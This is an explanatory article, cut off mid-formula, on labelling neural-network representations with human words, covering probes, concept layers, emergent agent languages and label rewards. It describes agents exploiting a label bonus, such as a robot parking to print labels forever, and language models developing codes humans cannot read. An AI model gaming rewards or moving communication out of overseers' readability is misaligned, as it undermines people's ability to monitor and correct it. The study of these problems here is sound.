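# Training AI systems to label their internal representations in human language

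## Representations, labels and what it takes to share a language

Labelling internal representations means attaching human words to the patterns of numbers inside a trained neural network. A network stores what it has learned as long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers have put words to those numbers by rewarding a system for producing the right word, building it so that its decisions pass through named concepts, or training a second network to translate the first network's numbers into words. The work is part of interpretability research, which studies how networks arrive at their outputs. It also relates to an older dispute over whether intelligent machines need symbols.

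### Networks, activations and two ways of learning

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Numbers such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings go in, pass through a series of layers, and come out as an answer. Each layer takes the list of numbers x from the layer before and computes a new list,

h = f(Wx + b),

where W is a table of weights, b a list of offsets and f a simple fixed rule, for instance "replace every negative number by zero". The list h that a layer produces for one particular input is an activation. A representation is the pattern in such activations by which the network encodes something about its input or its situation.

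The pattern is seldom contained in a single number. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of Word2Vec, a network-trained dictionary that assigns each English word a vector (an ordered list) of 300 numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Word2Vec represents meaning through the directions and distances between whole vectors, so a person can't find it by looking at individual numbers.

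Training sets a network's weights. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, such as ten thousand photographs, each marked "blocked" or "clear". The network produces an answer, a formula called the loss measures how far it is from the right one, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning doesn't use right answers. An agent in a state s picks an action a according to its policy π(a | s), a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It then receives a number r, called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ a little below 1 so that early rewards count for more than late ones.

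An imaginary robot carries boxes through a warehouse. Its state consists of a camera picture, a battery reading, the weight and wobble of the load, and some memory of the last few minutes. It can drive, turn, slow down, wait or head for the charger. It gets 10 points for a delivered box and loses 20 for a broken one, with a small deduction for every second that passes. After enough training, it detours around a stray pallet, slows down when carrying glassware and goes to the charger before its battery runs out. This behaviour depends on three conditions that people would call "aisle blocked", "battery low" and "load fragile", so the robot must encode them somewhere in its hidden vector (the activation of a middle layer, 256 numbers long). But the reward contains no words, and nothing has tied these words to the numbers. A blocked aisle might raise the 17th number by 0.8 and lower the 203rd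 by 0.5, and a fragile load might also raise the 17th.

Silver and Mitchell call each of those conditions a concept, meaning any object, collection or abstract idea that an agent can learn and represent. A symbol is a mark that refers to a concept. A label is a symbol that a person or program has assigned to a representation.

### Three tests of a shared language

Printing "aisle blocked" on the robot's display is easy. For the words to amount to a language that robot and foreman share, they have to pass three tests:

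- Agreement: the person and the system apply the word to the same cases.
- Prediction: from the word, the person can foretell what the system will do.
- Correction: when the word is wrong and the person changes it, the system's behaviour changes to match.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines agreement exactly and calls it name transfer. The idea can be pictured as a person with a row of knobs, one for each human concept, and a display of the machine's numbers. The person turns only the "fragile" knob, making the load more or less fragile, and watches which number moves. The name "fragile" can pass to that number under two conditions. The number must not change when the other knobs are turned and fragility stays fixed, and on average it must move steadily in one direction as fragility increases. This test is much stricter than matching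 a word to annotated examples. It also depends on who turns the knobs. Marconato and colleagues note that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and gibberish to the patient, and a packer and a robotics engineer could likewise mean different things by "fragile".

A label can pass the prediction test but fail this strict form of agreement. Marconato and colleagues discuss a classifier that must tell cats from dogs using two quantities labelled "tail" and "fur". Both animals have tails and fur, so these quantities should not help. In practice such classifiers can succeed because of concept leakage, which here means that the number labelled "fur" also encodes other information that separates the two species. Someone could predict the output quite well from the "fur" number while being wrong about what it encodes, and comparing the label with human annotations of fur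 would not reveal the problem.

The opposite failure, in which a label agrees with human judgment but doesn't predict the model's behavior, has occurred in a medical setting. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model from Alibaba. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases to be hazards needing attention. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) reproduced the physicians' labels almost perfectly, with a 98.2% chance of scoring a random hazard above a random harmless case (its AUROC). But the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%, so using the internal "hazard" label to predict the model's advice would have given the wrong answer for most of the hazards.

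A gap remains between the probe's score and the model's detection rate, but it is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The program that scored the model's answers looked for keywords and missed advice phrased in the third person. A refined version put the detection rate at 73%. The probe's score may also be somewhat inflated. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from Medicaid patients, so a classifier that only told the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

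In the same experiment, Basu and colleagues found a direction that predicted the model's errors fairly well but corrected few of them. They computed it by subtracting the average activation for hazards the model had missed from the average for those it had caught. The direction distinguished caught from missed hazards with an AUROC of 81%. They then pushed the activation along it to try to correct the misses. At ordinary strength, this fixed 5 of the 79 missed hazards but undid 5 of the 65 correct detections. At ten times that strength, it fixed 19 and undid 4, which left 76% of the misses uncorrected. These results come from one model and one task, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that retraining the weights might correct errors that pushing activations at run time does not.

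How much the correction test matters depends partly on what labels are for. In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability findings by the concrete decisions and interventions they make possible outside the field. By that standard, a foreman who reads "aisle blocked" and sees that the aisle is clear, but cannot correct the error, has gained little, though he can still send a person. Basu and colleagues similarly suggest that their probe could serve as an independent monitor that passes doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

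### Where labels can enter

One way to use the labels is to put them in the reward. At every step the robot outputs a word as well as a movement, and its reward becomes r = r_task + λ·c, where c is 1 if the word is correct and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the reward for a correct word. A similar method leaves the reward alone and adds a second training objective, called an auxiliary loss. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the combined loss as L = L_RL + βL_aux, where L_RL is the loss for the task itself and β is a weight. According to the paper, the extra output parts are used only during training and don't affect how the agent acts afterwards. Both methods directly train only for agreement between the robot's words and the correct labels, so the robot could print "load fragile" with perfect accuracy while some other part of the hidden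 vector controlled its wheels.

Labels can also be built into the decision path. The designer forces the hidden vector through three named numbers, one each for "aisle blocked", "battery low" and "load fragile", and the part of the network that chooses the action receives only those three. If the foreman changes "aisle blocked" from 1 to 0, the robot drives, because it has no other information about the aisle. This design seems to let the foreman predict and correct the robot's actions, but leakage can undermine both, and so can a layer that contributes little to the output. Basu and colleagues tested Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 medical concepts. Overwriting the concepts most closely tied to each hazard repaired about a fifth of the missed cases and broke about half of the correct ones. Overwriting randomly chosen concepts did no worse. Nearly all the concept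 values were close to zero before any overwriting, and the layer contributed almost nothing to the model's output.

The remaining option leaves the robot unchanged and trains a second network to interpret its hidden vector. This network is called a probe if it returns a word from a fixed list, or a verbalizer if it returns a description in free text. The approach suits existing systems that nobody wants to retrain. However, it can only show that the network's output agrees with the expected answers. Marconato and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the concepts an outside network extracts hold the same information as the representation. Researchers call this the problem of faithfulness.

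### Why want labels at all

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) base their argument in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* on what people need. They set aside whether an AI system must reason in symbols and ask how a person could deal with one that does not. They consider three options. First, people could learn to understand the machine's own representations, which they dismiss as a poor way for humans to design their own future. Second, people and machines could exchange raw data, meaning images, video clips and recorded movements. Third, the machine could maintain an interface in symbols its users already understand, alongside whatever it computes with internally. They see little reason to expect that abstractions a system forms for its own efficiency will match human ones. The languages that artificial agents develop among themselves are an extreme example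 of this mismatch.

An example from Marconato and colleagues illustrates the case against raw data. A classifier accepts a photograph of a red sports car, and an explanation tool highlights the pixels that mattered most. The highlighted patch covers the car but doesn't show whether the classifier responded to "car", "red" or "sporty", so nobody can tell how it will treat a red bus. Similarly, a highlighted patch in the warehouse robot's camera picture doesn't show whether the robot responded to a box because it blocks the aisle or because it is marked as glass. Raw data is also a poor way for people to give the robot advice. A foreman can say "never take fragile loads over the ramp" in one sentence, but conveying that rule by ranking pairs of recorded trips would take a great many trips.

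This is plausible, but the paper supports it with argument rather than measurements. It claims that raw data alone places an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people but reports no experiment on cognitive load. It appeared in a conference track for speculative "blue sky" ideas, and it acknowledges that any learned link between a word and a system's data will be "noisy at best", that the list of words will usually be incomplete, and that a system that outperforms people may use concepts for which they have no word. In one of its case studies, a program draws samples from an opaque decision-maker and fits a symbolic model to them, using concepts that the user has supplied. The explanation comes from the fitted model, so it is only as good as the fit, and people's need for symbols does not show that an accurate symbolic account of the system exists.

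Silver and Mitchell make the bolder claim that symbols help the agent too. In their view, thinking consists of operations on activation vectors, and symbols describe that process. But once an agent has tied its internal concepts to external symbols, the symbols constrain what it learns next. For example, the existence of the word "fruit" suggests that fruits are a useful category, while no such word exists for a random handful of products from a hardware store. Machine learning researchers call this kind of leaning toward certain categories an inductive bias. Silver and Mitchell propose an architecture based on this idea but have not built it.

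Their main experimental support comes from Silver and Galila (2021), in *Learning Arithmetic from Handwritten Images with the Aid of Symbols*, who trained networks to do sums on images of handwritten digits. Some of the networks also had to label each digit as it came in. Training covered 80 of the 100 possible digit pairs, with only four image examples of each. On new images of those 80 pairs, accuracy rose steadily with the share of training examples that carried labels. On the 20 pairs left out of training, accuracy stayed below 5% however many labels the network had seen.

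Silver and Galila then changed the form of the label. The original "one-hot" code marks a digit with a single 1 in one of ten positions, so it only names the digit. A "thermometer" code represents 5 with five 1s in a row, so it also shows the quantity. In a simplified test that used only addition and replaced handwriting with clean symbols, both kinds of network were perfect on the pairs they had trained on. The one-hot networks scored 5% on unseen pairs, while the thermometer networks scored 90%. The gain came from the structure of the code, though some of it may have come from the thermometer networks also giving their answers in that form. The label "load fragile" is much closer to a one-hot code, because it names a condition without showing anything about it.

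Work on reinforcement learning gives the conjecture some independent support. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), agents trained with an auxiliary loss to predict short verbal explanations got better at predicting them well before they mastered the task. The paper interprets this as evidence that language gives a steadier signal about the task's structure than reward does. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* adds that auxiliary targets help most when they matter for the task and the agent cannot get them from its current observation. The robot would therefore learn little from predicting "battery low", which a gauge already reports, and more from predicting "aisle blocked" when the pallet is around the corner and the robot has to remember it.

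Two recent studies of language models suggest that the words that help a machine learn can differ from the words that help people. Both trained models on written-out reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the texts that raised accuracy most came from R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but human readers rated these texts the least comprehensible and the most tiring. The texts that readers found clearest improved accuracy the least. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), from Kambhampati's own group, reports the same pattern and finds that training on incorrect reasoning sometimes worked better than training on correct reasoning. Both studies used long passages of text rather than labels on an activation, so they count against Silver and Mitchell only by analogy. They count more directly against the expectation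 that using human words is enough to reduce the reader's effort, because R1's reasoning is written entirely in human words.

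## Emergent languages and why people cannot read them

Artificial agents that have to cooperate can develop their own code if nobody gives them one. Researchers call this code an emergent language, a set of symbols whose use arises because training rewards the agents for succeeding together. People cannot read this machine-only language without translation. The reason has little to do with neural networks and can be seen in a game small enough to work through by hand.

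### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the game in his book *Convention* (1969). One player, the sender, sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 if not. The signals have no meaning at the start.

Suppose the warehouse robot is the sender. Its three states are "aisle blocked", "battery low" and "load fragile", and it can transmit A, B or C to a second robot, which must clear the aisle, bring a battery or fetch padding. A perfect code gives each state its own signal, so there are 3! = 6 perfect codes, and all six earn the full payoff in every round. If the foreman's manual lists A for "aisle blocked", B for "battery low" and C for "load fragile", only one of the six matches it, and nothing in the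 payoff favours that one. With ten states and ten signals, there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and still only one matches the manual.

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) uses urns to explain how players can arrive at a code by trial and error. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball per signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball per act. Both draw at random, and after a successful round each adds another ball of the kind it drew. Suppose the aisle is blocked, the sender happens to draw B, and the receiver happens to clear the aisle. The sender's "aisle blocked" urn now has two B balls out of four, so the probability of drawing B has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Early chance successes like this can develop into a convention. Argiento and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that with two states,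 two signals and two acts, the procedure eventually yields a one-to-one match between states and signals, though chance determines which signal goes with which state.

Measuring the information in the signals doesn't help to identify the code either. Freeborn defines the information that a signal m carries about a state s as log₂[P(s | m)/P(s)], where P(s) is the probability of the state before the signal and P(s | m) is the probability after it. In the robots' game, the three states are equally likely, so under all six codes a signal raises the probability of one state from 1/3 to 1 and carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information about it.

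### Two networks and a pair of photographs

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, played a version of Lewis's game with neural networks and real photographs. They wanted to know whether the networks' symbols would come to stand for things that people have words for. A round of this referential game runs as follows:

1. A program draws two of 463 everyday concepts, such as "cat" and "apple", takes a photograph of each, and marks one of them at random as the target.
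2. An existing image-recognition network turns each photograph into a vector of either 1,000 or 4,096 numbers.
3. The sender receives both vectors, always with the target first. It assigns a probability to every symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and a random draw from those probabilities selects one symbol.
4. The receiver gets the symbol and the two image vectors in random order. It converts all three into vectors of 50 numbers, computes how well the symbol's vector matches each image's, and picks an image by a random draw that favours the better match.
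5. Both get 1 if the receiver picked the target and 0 otherwise.

Both networks start with random weights and share none of them. They learn through an update rule called REINFORCE, which in its basic form is

θ ← θ + αR∇ log π(v | x),

where θ stands for the sender's weights, x for the images it received, v for the symbol it sent, R for the payoff and α for a small step size. The term ∇ log π(v | x) is the direction in weight space that makes v more probable for those images. After a win the weights move in that direction, and after a loss R is 0 and they stay put. The receiver's weights change in the same way, with the chosen image in place of the symbol. It is the neural counterpart of adding a ball to an urn, except that one adjustment also affects the response to similar images.

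After 50,000 training steps, every pair of networks succeeded in 99 to 100% of test rounds. The number of symbols they used depended on the sender's design. An "informed" sender, built to compare the two image vectors number by number, used between 10 and 58 symbols. An "agnostic" sender, a general-purpose network without that built-in comparison, used only 2, even when 100 were available.

Two symbols are enough because the receiver only has to choose between two pictures. A rule such as "symbol 1 if the target is the darker picture, symbol 2 if it is the lighter" would win nearly every round without a word for any of the 463 concepts. Lazaridou and colleagues thought that the two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. That can't be the whole code, because any fixed division of pictures into two groups puts both pictures in the same group at least half of the time. The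 receiver would then have to guess, so success would not exceed about 75%.

Lazaridou and colleagues checked the symbols against human categories more systematically, using a measure called purity. They grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each one, and compared the groups with 20 categories that psychologists had drawn up, such as "weapon" and "mammal". Purity is the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. For example, if one symbol covers six mammals and four weapons, and another covers five vehicles, three fruits and two mammals, purity is (6 + 5)/20, or 55%. The trained senders scored between 19% and 46%.

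These figures need a baseline, because purity tends to rise with the number of groups. It would be 100% for any code that gave each object its own symbol, but at most 10% for a code with two symbols and 20 categories of equal size. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore shuffled the symbols among the objects at random, keeping the number of objects per symbol the same, and subtracted the resulting purity from the observed purity. The best sender's 46% was 27 percentage points above chance, and the two-symbol senders were 15 points above it. All the differences were statistically significant, so the symbols were related to human categories, but only loosely.

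The networks might have been matching details of the particular photographs. Lazaridou and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing the sender and receiver different pictures of the same kind of thing. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The table compares the two versions of the game for senders that received the 4,096-number vectors.

| Sender | Vocabulary | Symbols used, same → different pictures | Purity | Points above chance |
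|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 38 → 43 | 41% → 45% | 23 → 21 |
| Informed | 10 | 10 → 10 | 32% → 37% | 17 → 19 |
| Agnostic | 100 | 2 → 2 | 19% → 23% | 15 → 7 |
| Agnostic | 10 | 2 → 3 | 21% → 28% | 15 → 12 |

Lazaridou and colleagues interpret the small rise in purity as the expected effect of the change. But the margin over chance fell in three of the four cases, so there is only weak evidence that different pictures led to more human-like meanings. The symbols became much more readable only when the researchers also taught the sender the conventional names of objects.

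### Success on pictures of nothing

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both versions of the game with the informed sender, using 100 random starting points for each, and examined the networks' internal representations as well as their symbols. To compare two sets of representations, they computed how similar each pair of photographs was in the first set, did the same in the second, and correlated the two lists. A score of 1 means all the pairs rank in the same order of similarity in both sets.

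In the same-picture game, 96 of the 100 pairs learned to communicate. Their sender and receiver representations matched each other almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, but each scored only 0.33 against the original image vectors. In the four pairs that failed, the representations stayed closer to the image vectors (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver) and further from each other (0.39). The representations in the successful pairs therefore became similar by moving away from the image vectors, which probably did reflect human concepts because they came from a network trained to recognise objects.

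The similarity between some pictures changed greatly. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original vectors and −0.27 in the sender's representation. The similarity between a picture of a cabin in a field and a picture of a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Networks trained on identical pictures still succeeded 95% of the time, and those trained on different pictures 87%, where guessing would give 50%. The second group did better on noise than on new rounds of its own game, where it scored 83%. Noise contains no objects, so the code cannot have depended on recognising them. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that networks can win by computing something like a hash, a short code derived from the raw numbers of an image, perhaps even from its pixels.

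In a final test, Bouchacourt and Baroni kept each pair of noise images but switched which one was the target. The sender's most probable symbol changed in over 99% of cases. They concluded that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two images, and the figure supports this. If the sender had named each image on its own, two random images would have shared a name at least 1% of the time, since there were only 100 names. Such a symbol has no equivalent in a human dictionary, because the sender can use different symbols for the same picture of a beaver depending on the picture beside it.

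### Codes with parts

Human language is compositional, which means the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Someone who knows "red" and "square" can understand "red square" without having seen one. An emergent language with this property might be easier to decode.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied when natural language emerges between agents. Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, but the answerer doesn't know which two. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. Both agents receive +1 if both attributes are right and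 −10 otherwise. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and kept the rest, about 13, for testing.

All the agents reached 100% on the objects they had trained on. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two turns to send a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, both (14, 31) and (40, 1) meant a filled red triangle. This code had no entry for objects absent from training, and the agents got both attributes right in only 25.6% of the test cases.

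Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to what looked like the natural size, 3 symbols for the questioner (one per attribute) and 12 for the answerer (one per value). The score on unseen objects rose to 38.5%, but the code was still not compositional. The questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer's second symbol had no meaning without the first.

A compositional code appeared only after the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could then no longer tell the first question from the second, so each question had to mean the same thing in either round. The questioner used Y to ask about shape and X to ask about colour, and the answerer's 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X. Removing every easier strategy raised the score on unseen objects to 74.4%, a large gain, though the test set was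 small.

Richer settings can also produce structure. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) placed two agents on a five-by-five grid, where each could see only the nine cells around itself. In one game, two items have different scores and each agent sees only one of the scores. Both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. In the other game, the agents must collect the items in the order they appear. An agent can send one of four symbols at each step, so a message builds up over several steps as a chain of symbols.

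The study measured compositionality by topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two messages are and how different the situations that prompted them are. This correlation generally rose as more agents trained together, then levelled off. The study also reports displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not present. In the timing game, agents could exchange symbols only when they stood in adjacent cells, after the items had appeared, but a simple classifier could use the messages to predict when and where an item had appeared with better than chance accuracy.

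In the same experiments, two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7% of episodes in the scoring game, but when either played with a copy of itself, success fell to 6.5%. Each had learned to respond to its partner's messages but not to its own, so an observer would have to learn two languages to follow one conversation. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) found stable hybrid codes in Lewis's game too, when the players could choose their partners. In the foraging game, letting agents practise with copies of themselves raised success with a copy to 96.8%, and training three agents together raised it to 94.4% without such practice. Both changes made the agents' languages more alike, but neither encouraged the agents to develop a language resembling a human one.

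### Structure without a dictionary

Compositional structure reduces how many meanings a reader has to learn, but doesn't reveal what they are. In the game of Kottur and colleagues, a reader of the final code must learn three question symbols and twelve answers instead of a separate code for each of 64 objects. Yet the three questions could be assigned to the attributes in 3! ways, and the answers to each attribute's values in 4! ways. That makes 6 × 24³ = 82,944 possible codes, all equally compositional and equally successful. Topographic similarity can't distinguish them either. Swapping every 1 with every 4, for example, would leave the differences between messages unchanged, and therefore the score.

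Structure in the messages can also mislead a reader about what the receiver does with them. Freeborn gives the example of a professor who wears either a dress or a suit, in red or blue. One sender signals the type of clothing, a second signals the colour, and together they identify the outfit. An observer would see a language with two parts, but the standard receiver learns a separate response to each of the four combinations. It has not learned what either signal means by itself, such as "dress" or "red", so if one signal is lost, it cannot use the other. Freeborn shows that receivers can learn the parts if the model is changed so that they reinforce their responses to each part separately.

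Recovering the entries requires outside information. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches a record of messages and their meanings for the strongest statistical pairing of a symbol string with a meaning, removes it from the record, and repeats. In one game, it paired "3, 6" with "not gray", "7, 7" with "not blue" and "4, 5" with "not yellow". The three strings share no symbol that could stand for "not". The algorithm needs someone to have described each situation in human terms beforehand, and there is no true dictionary to check its output against.

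Its entries do work in practice, however. In *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook* (2026), Boldt and Mortensen built simple rule-based agents that used such entries to communicate effectively with the original networks. The strength of the phrasebook's pairings predicted the agents' success better than topographic similarity did. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) notes that interpreting emergent languages otherwise takes a lot of manual analysis.

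Even when the correct answers are available, a decoder may recover only part of the meaning. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a probe that had to identify an agent's situation from its emergent symbols was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It scored 100% on a human-designed code, but that code assigned symbols to situations by a fixed rule, so a perfect score is unsurprising.

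These agents all began without human language, but even language models, which begin with a great deal of it, can move away from it. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) paired commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic in an imaginary medical emergency. One model receives the symptoms of a cube-shaped alien, and the other has the table of treatments, which changes every round. Each character they send uses up a second. The models' weights stay fixed, but they have access to earlier rounds, and in some runs they can discuss those rounds afterwards without a time penalty.

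With 2,000 characters per round, the models kept to English. With 150 characters and the chance to confer, they often developed a compressed code. Average perplexity, a measure of how badly an English language model predicts the messages, rose from about 320 to 1,700. The codes were compositional, and the models could correctly produce and decode combinations they had never used before, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the codes as incomprehensible to humans. High perplexity alone doesn't prove that, since a terse telegram would also score high, but it shows how far the messages had departed from ordinary English.

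Newcomers could learn the codes from use alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one model with a newcomer that had seen earlier messages and the accompanying actions, but not the discussions in which the others had defined their terms. Newcomers learned the code, including weaker models that had failed to develop one themselves. They also asked their partners what terms meant, more often when a term could not be worked out from its parts, and less often the more rounds they had seen.

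## Adding a reward for correct labels to reinforcement learning

In Lewis's signalling game, the two warehouse robots get the full payoff with any of six codes, only one of which matches the foreman's manual. A bonus λ for every signal that agrees with the manual breaks the tie. The robots then average 1 + λ per round with the manual's code, 1 + λ/3 with each of the three codes that share one signal with it, and 1 with each of the two that share none. Any λ above zero makes the manual's code the best, because using it doesn't reduce the robots' original payoff. In most tasks, however, a bonus for correct words can conflict with doing the task well.

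### What the bonus pays for

With a label-prediction reward, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r_task + λ·r_label)],

the expected discounted sum of both rewards over all steps t. The label reward can be the plain 1 or 0 for a right or wrong word, or it can be log p(y*), the logarithm of the probability that the agent's labelling output gave to the correct label y*. This is 0 when the correct label has probability 1, and it becomes very negative as that probability approaches zero.

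The two versions favour different outputs. Suppose a blurred camera picture leaves a 70% chance that the aisle is blocked. Under the 1-or-0 reward, the robot does best by printing "aisle blocked" every time. Under the logarithmic reward, giving "aisle blocked" a probability of q earns 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 0.7, so the foreman can also see how doubtful the label is. A longer trip never lowers the total 1-or-0 reward, but each step where the robot is unsure of the label reduces the total logarithmic reward.

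The number λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up for one more correct label. At λ = 0, labels don't affect the reward, and at λ = 10, a correct label earns as much reward as delivering a box.

This reward also requires correct labels, which a program can write if the agent trains in a simulator. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, a program fills in a template at every step with the agent's position, its goal and current subgoal, its last action and whatever it is carrying. Of the 90 words and marks in the template, 24 vary. Outside simulators, people can annotate recordings, a larger model can provide the labels, or a program can compare the agent's prediction with what the agent observes next.

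Nearly all such labels describe the agent's situation, not its hidden vector. If a pallet stands around the corner, the simulator's label is "aisle blocked" whether or not the robot's 256 numbers encode the pallet. The one exception in the template above is whether the last action brought the agent "closer" to its goal or "farther" from it. That word depends on the change in the agent's own estimate of future reward, so it describes something internal.

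### Reward term, auxiliary loss and alternation

Labels can enter training through a reward term, an auxiliary loss, or a separate labelling exercise that alternates with the task. People often confuse these designs because all three produce an agent that outputs human words.

A reward for correct labels also reinforces the actions that come before them. In a task with many steps, the payoff R in the REINFORCE rule becomes G, the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow an action. With a label reward, G includes the bonus for every later correct label. If the robot turns left into an aisle where its next five labels happen to be correct, the left turn becomes more probable, even if it didn't help with the delivery.

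An auxiliary loss does not change G. The loss is usually −log p(y*), and its gradient flows back from the labelling output into the layers it shares with the output that chooses actions. *A Self-Supervised Auxiliary Loss for Deep RL in Partially Observable Settings* (2021) makes the same distinction, noting that gradient methods optimise an auxiliary loss directly, whereas an added reward works only through reinforcement learning. In an early example, *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), an agent learned to predict the words of its instructions from what it saw. The paper notes that these words also make a trained agent's behaviour easier to interpret. The template study also uses an auxiliary loss.

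*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* includes an experiment showing that a loss for predicting explanations can change an agent's behaviour without changing the reward. Agents had to pick the odd one out among several objects. During training, the correct object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the full reward by attending to any of the three. Some agents also had to predict explanations that mentioned only one property, such as texture. In later tests, a different object stood out in each property, and these agents chose by the property in their explanations more than 85% of the time. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour.

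Under alternation, the agent switches between training on the task and training on a labelling exercise, using shared layers for both. *ZeroHero* (2026) trains small language agents by alternating reinforcement learning on the task with phases in which the agent learns to reproduce a teacher's text. To protect task performance, it makes a frozen copy of the agent at the start of each language phase and penalises the agent for departing from the copy's choice of actions. During the task phases, another loss term keeps the agent's language close to that of an earlier version.

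Alternating between two kinds of training can fail altogether. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trained a language model from random weights to predict the next word in ordinary text for a while, then alternated this training with a summarising game that rewarded successful communication. In four runs the reward never rose, and the model's output soon turned into nonsense. Because the game didn't reward using the correct label, it tests the alternation more than the reward for correct labels.

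### A route that is easier to describe

The danger of a true reward term shows up in a simple choice. Suppose the robot can take two routes to the packing station and prints ten labels on either. Route A crosses a busy loading area. It is the quicker one and earns 10 points of task reward, but the camera picture is cluttered and only 6 of the labels are correct on average. Route B follows an empty, well-lit corridor around the building. The extra time costs a point, so it earns 9, and 9.5 of the labels are correct. Without discounting, the totals are

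- Route A: 10 + 6λ
- Route B: 9 + 9.5λ

The two routes' total rewards are equal at λ = (10 − 9)/(9.5 − 6), or about 0.29. At λ = 0.1, route A has the higher total, 10.6 to 9.95. At λ = 0.5, route B has the higher total, 13.75 to 13, so the robot takes the worse route because it is easier to describe.

The logarithmic reward has the same problem. If the robot gives each correct label a probability of 60% on route A and 95% on route B, the ten labels earn a total of about −5.1 on route A and −0.5 on route B. The robot switches to route B when λ reaches about 0.22.

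It would be hard to find a safe λ in advance. The switching point is the task reward lost divided by the label reward gained, and the designer would need to know the smallest such ratio among all the things the robot could do. For a detour that loses 0.1 points of task reward and gains two correct labels, the switching point is λ = 0.05. The robot could also park in front of a wall and correctly print "aisle blocked" forever. With γ = 0.99, that would earn λ/(1 − γ) = 100λ before the deduction for time, so at λ = 0.1 it would earn about as much as delivering a box.

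### Keeping the bonus away from the wheels

One remedy is to apply the bonus only to the labelling output. At each step the robot produces a movement and a word. Training can update the movement using only the task reward and the word using only the label reward. Route A then scores 10 and route B scores 9, whatever the value of λ. This works as long as nobody acts on the words. If a second robot acts on them, the words affect deliveries and should be trained partly on the task reward. That exposes them to language drift, the gradual loss of human meaning, which several multi-agent systems from 2024 and 2025 try to prevent.

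Once the bonus is confined in this way, it is close to an auxiliary loss. Averaged over the random choice of word, the 1-or-0 reward gives a weight update proportional to p(y*)∇ log p(y*), while the auxiliary loss gives one proportional to ∇ log p(y*), so the two differ only by the factor p(y*). If the correct word currently has a probability of 1%, the reward's average update is a hundred times smaller, because the robot is rewarded only when it happens to choose that word. The auxiliary loss therefore makes better use of the correct label when it is known. A reward makes more sense when a checker can score an answer but can't supply the right one, as when a description is rewarded if another network can rebuild the activation from it.

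Both remedies still change the shared layers, which can affect the robot's driving. A designer can stop the gradient from reaching those layers, but the labelling output is then only a probe on a network that training on the labels has not changed.

The oldest remedy comes with a proof. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add a certain kind of reward to every move from a state s to a state s′ without changing which policy is best. The added reward must have the form

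F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

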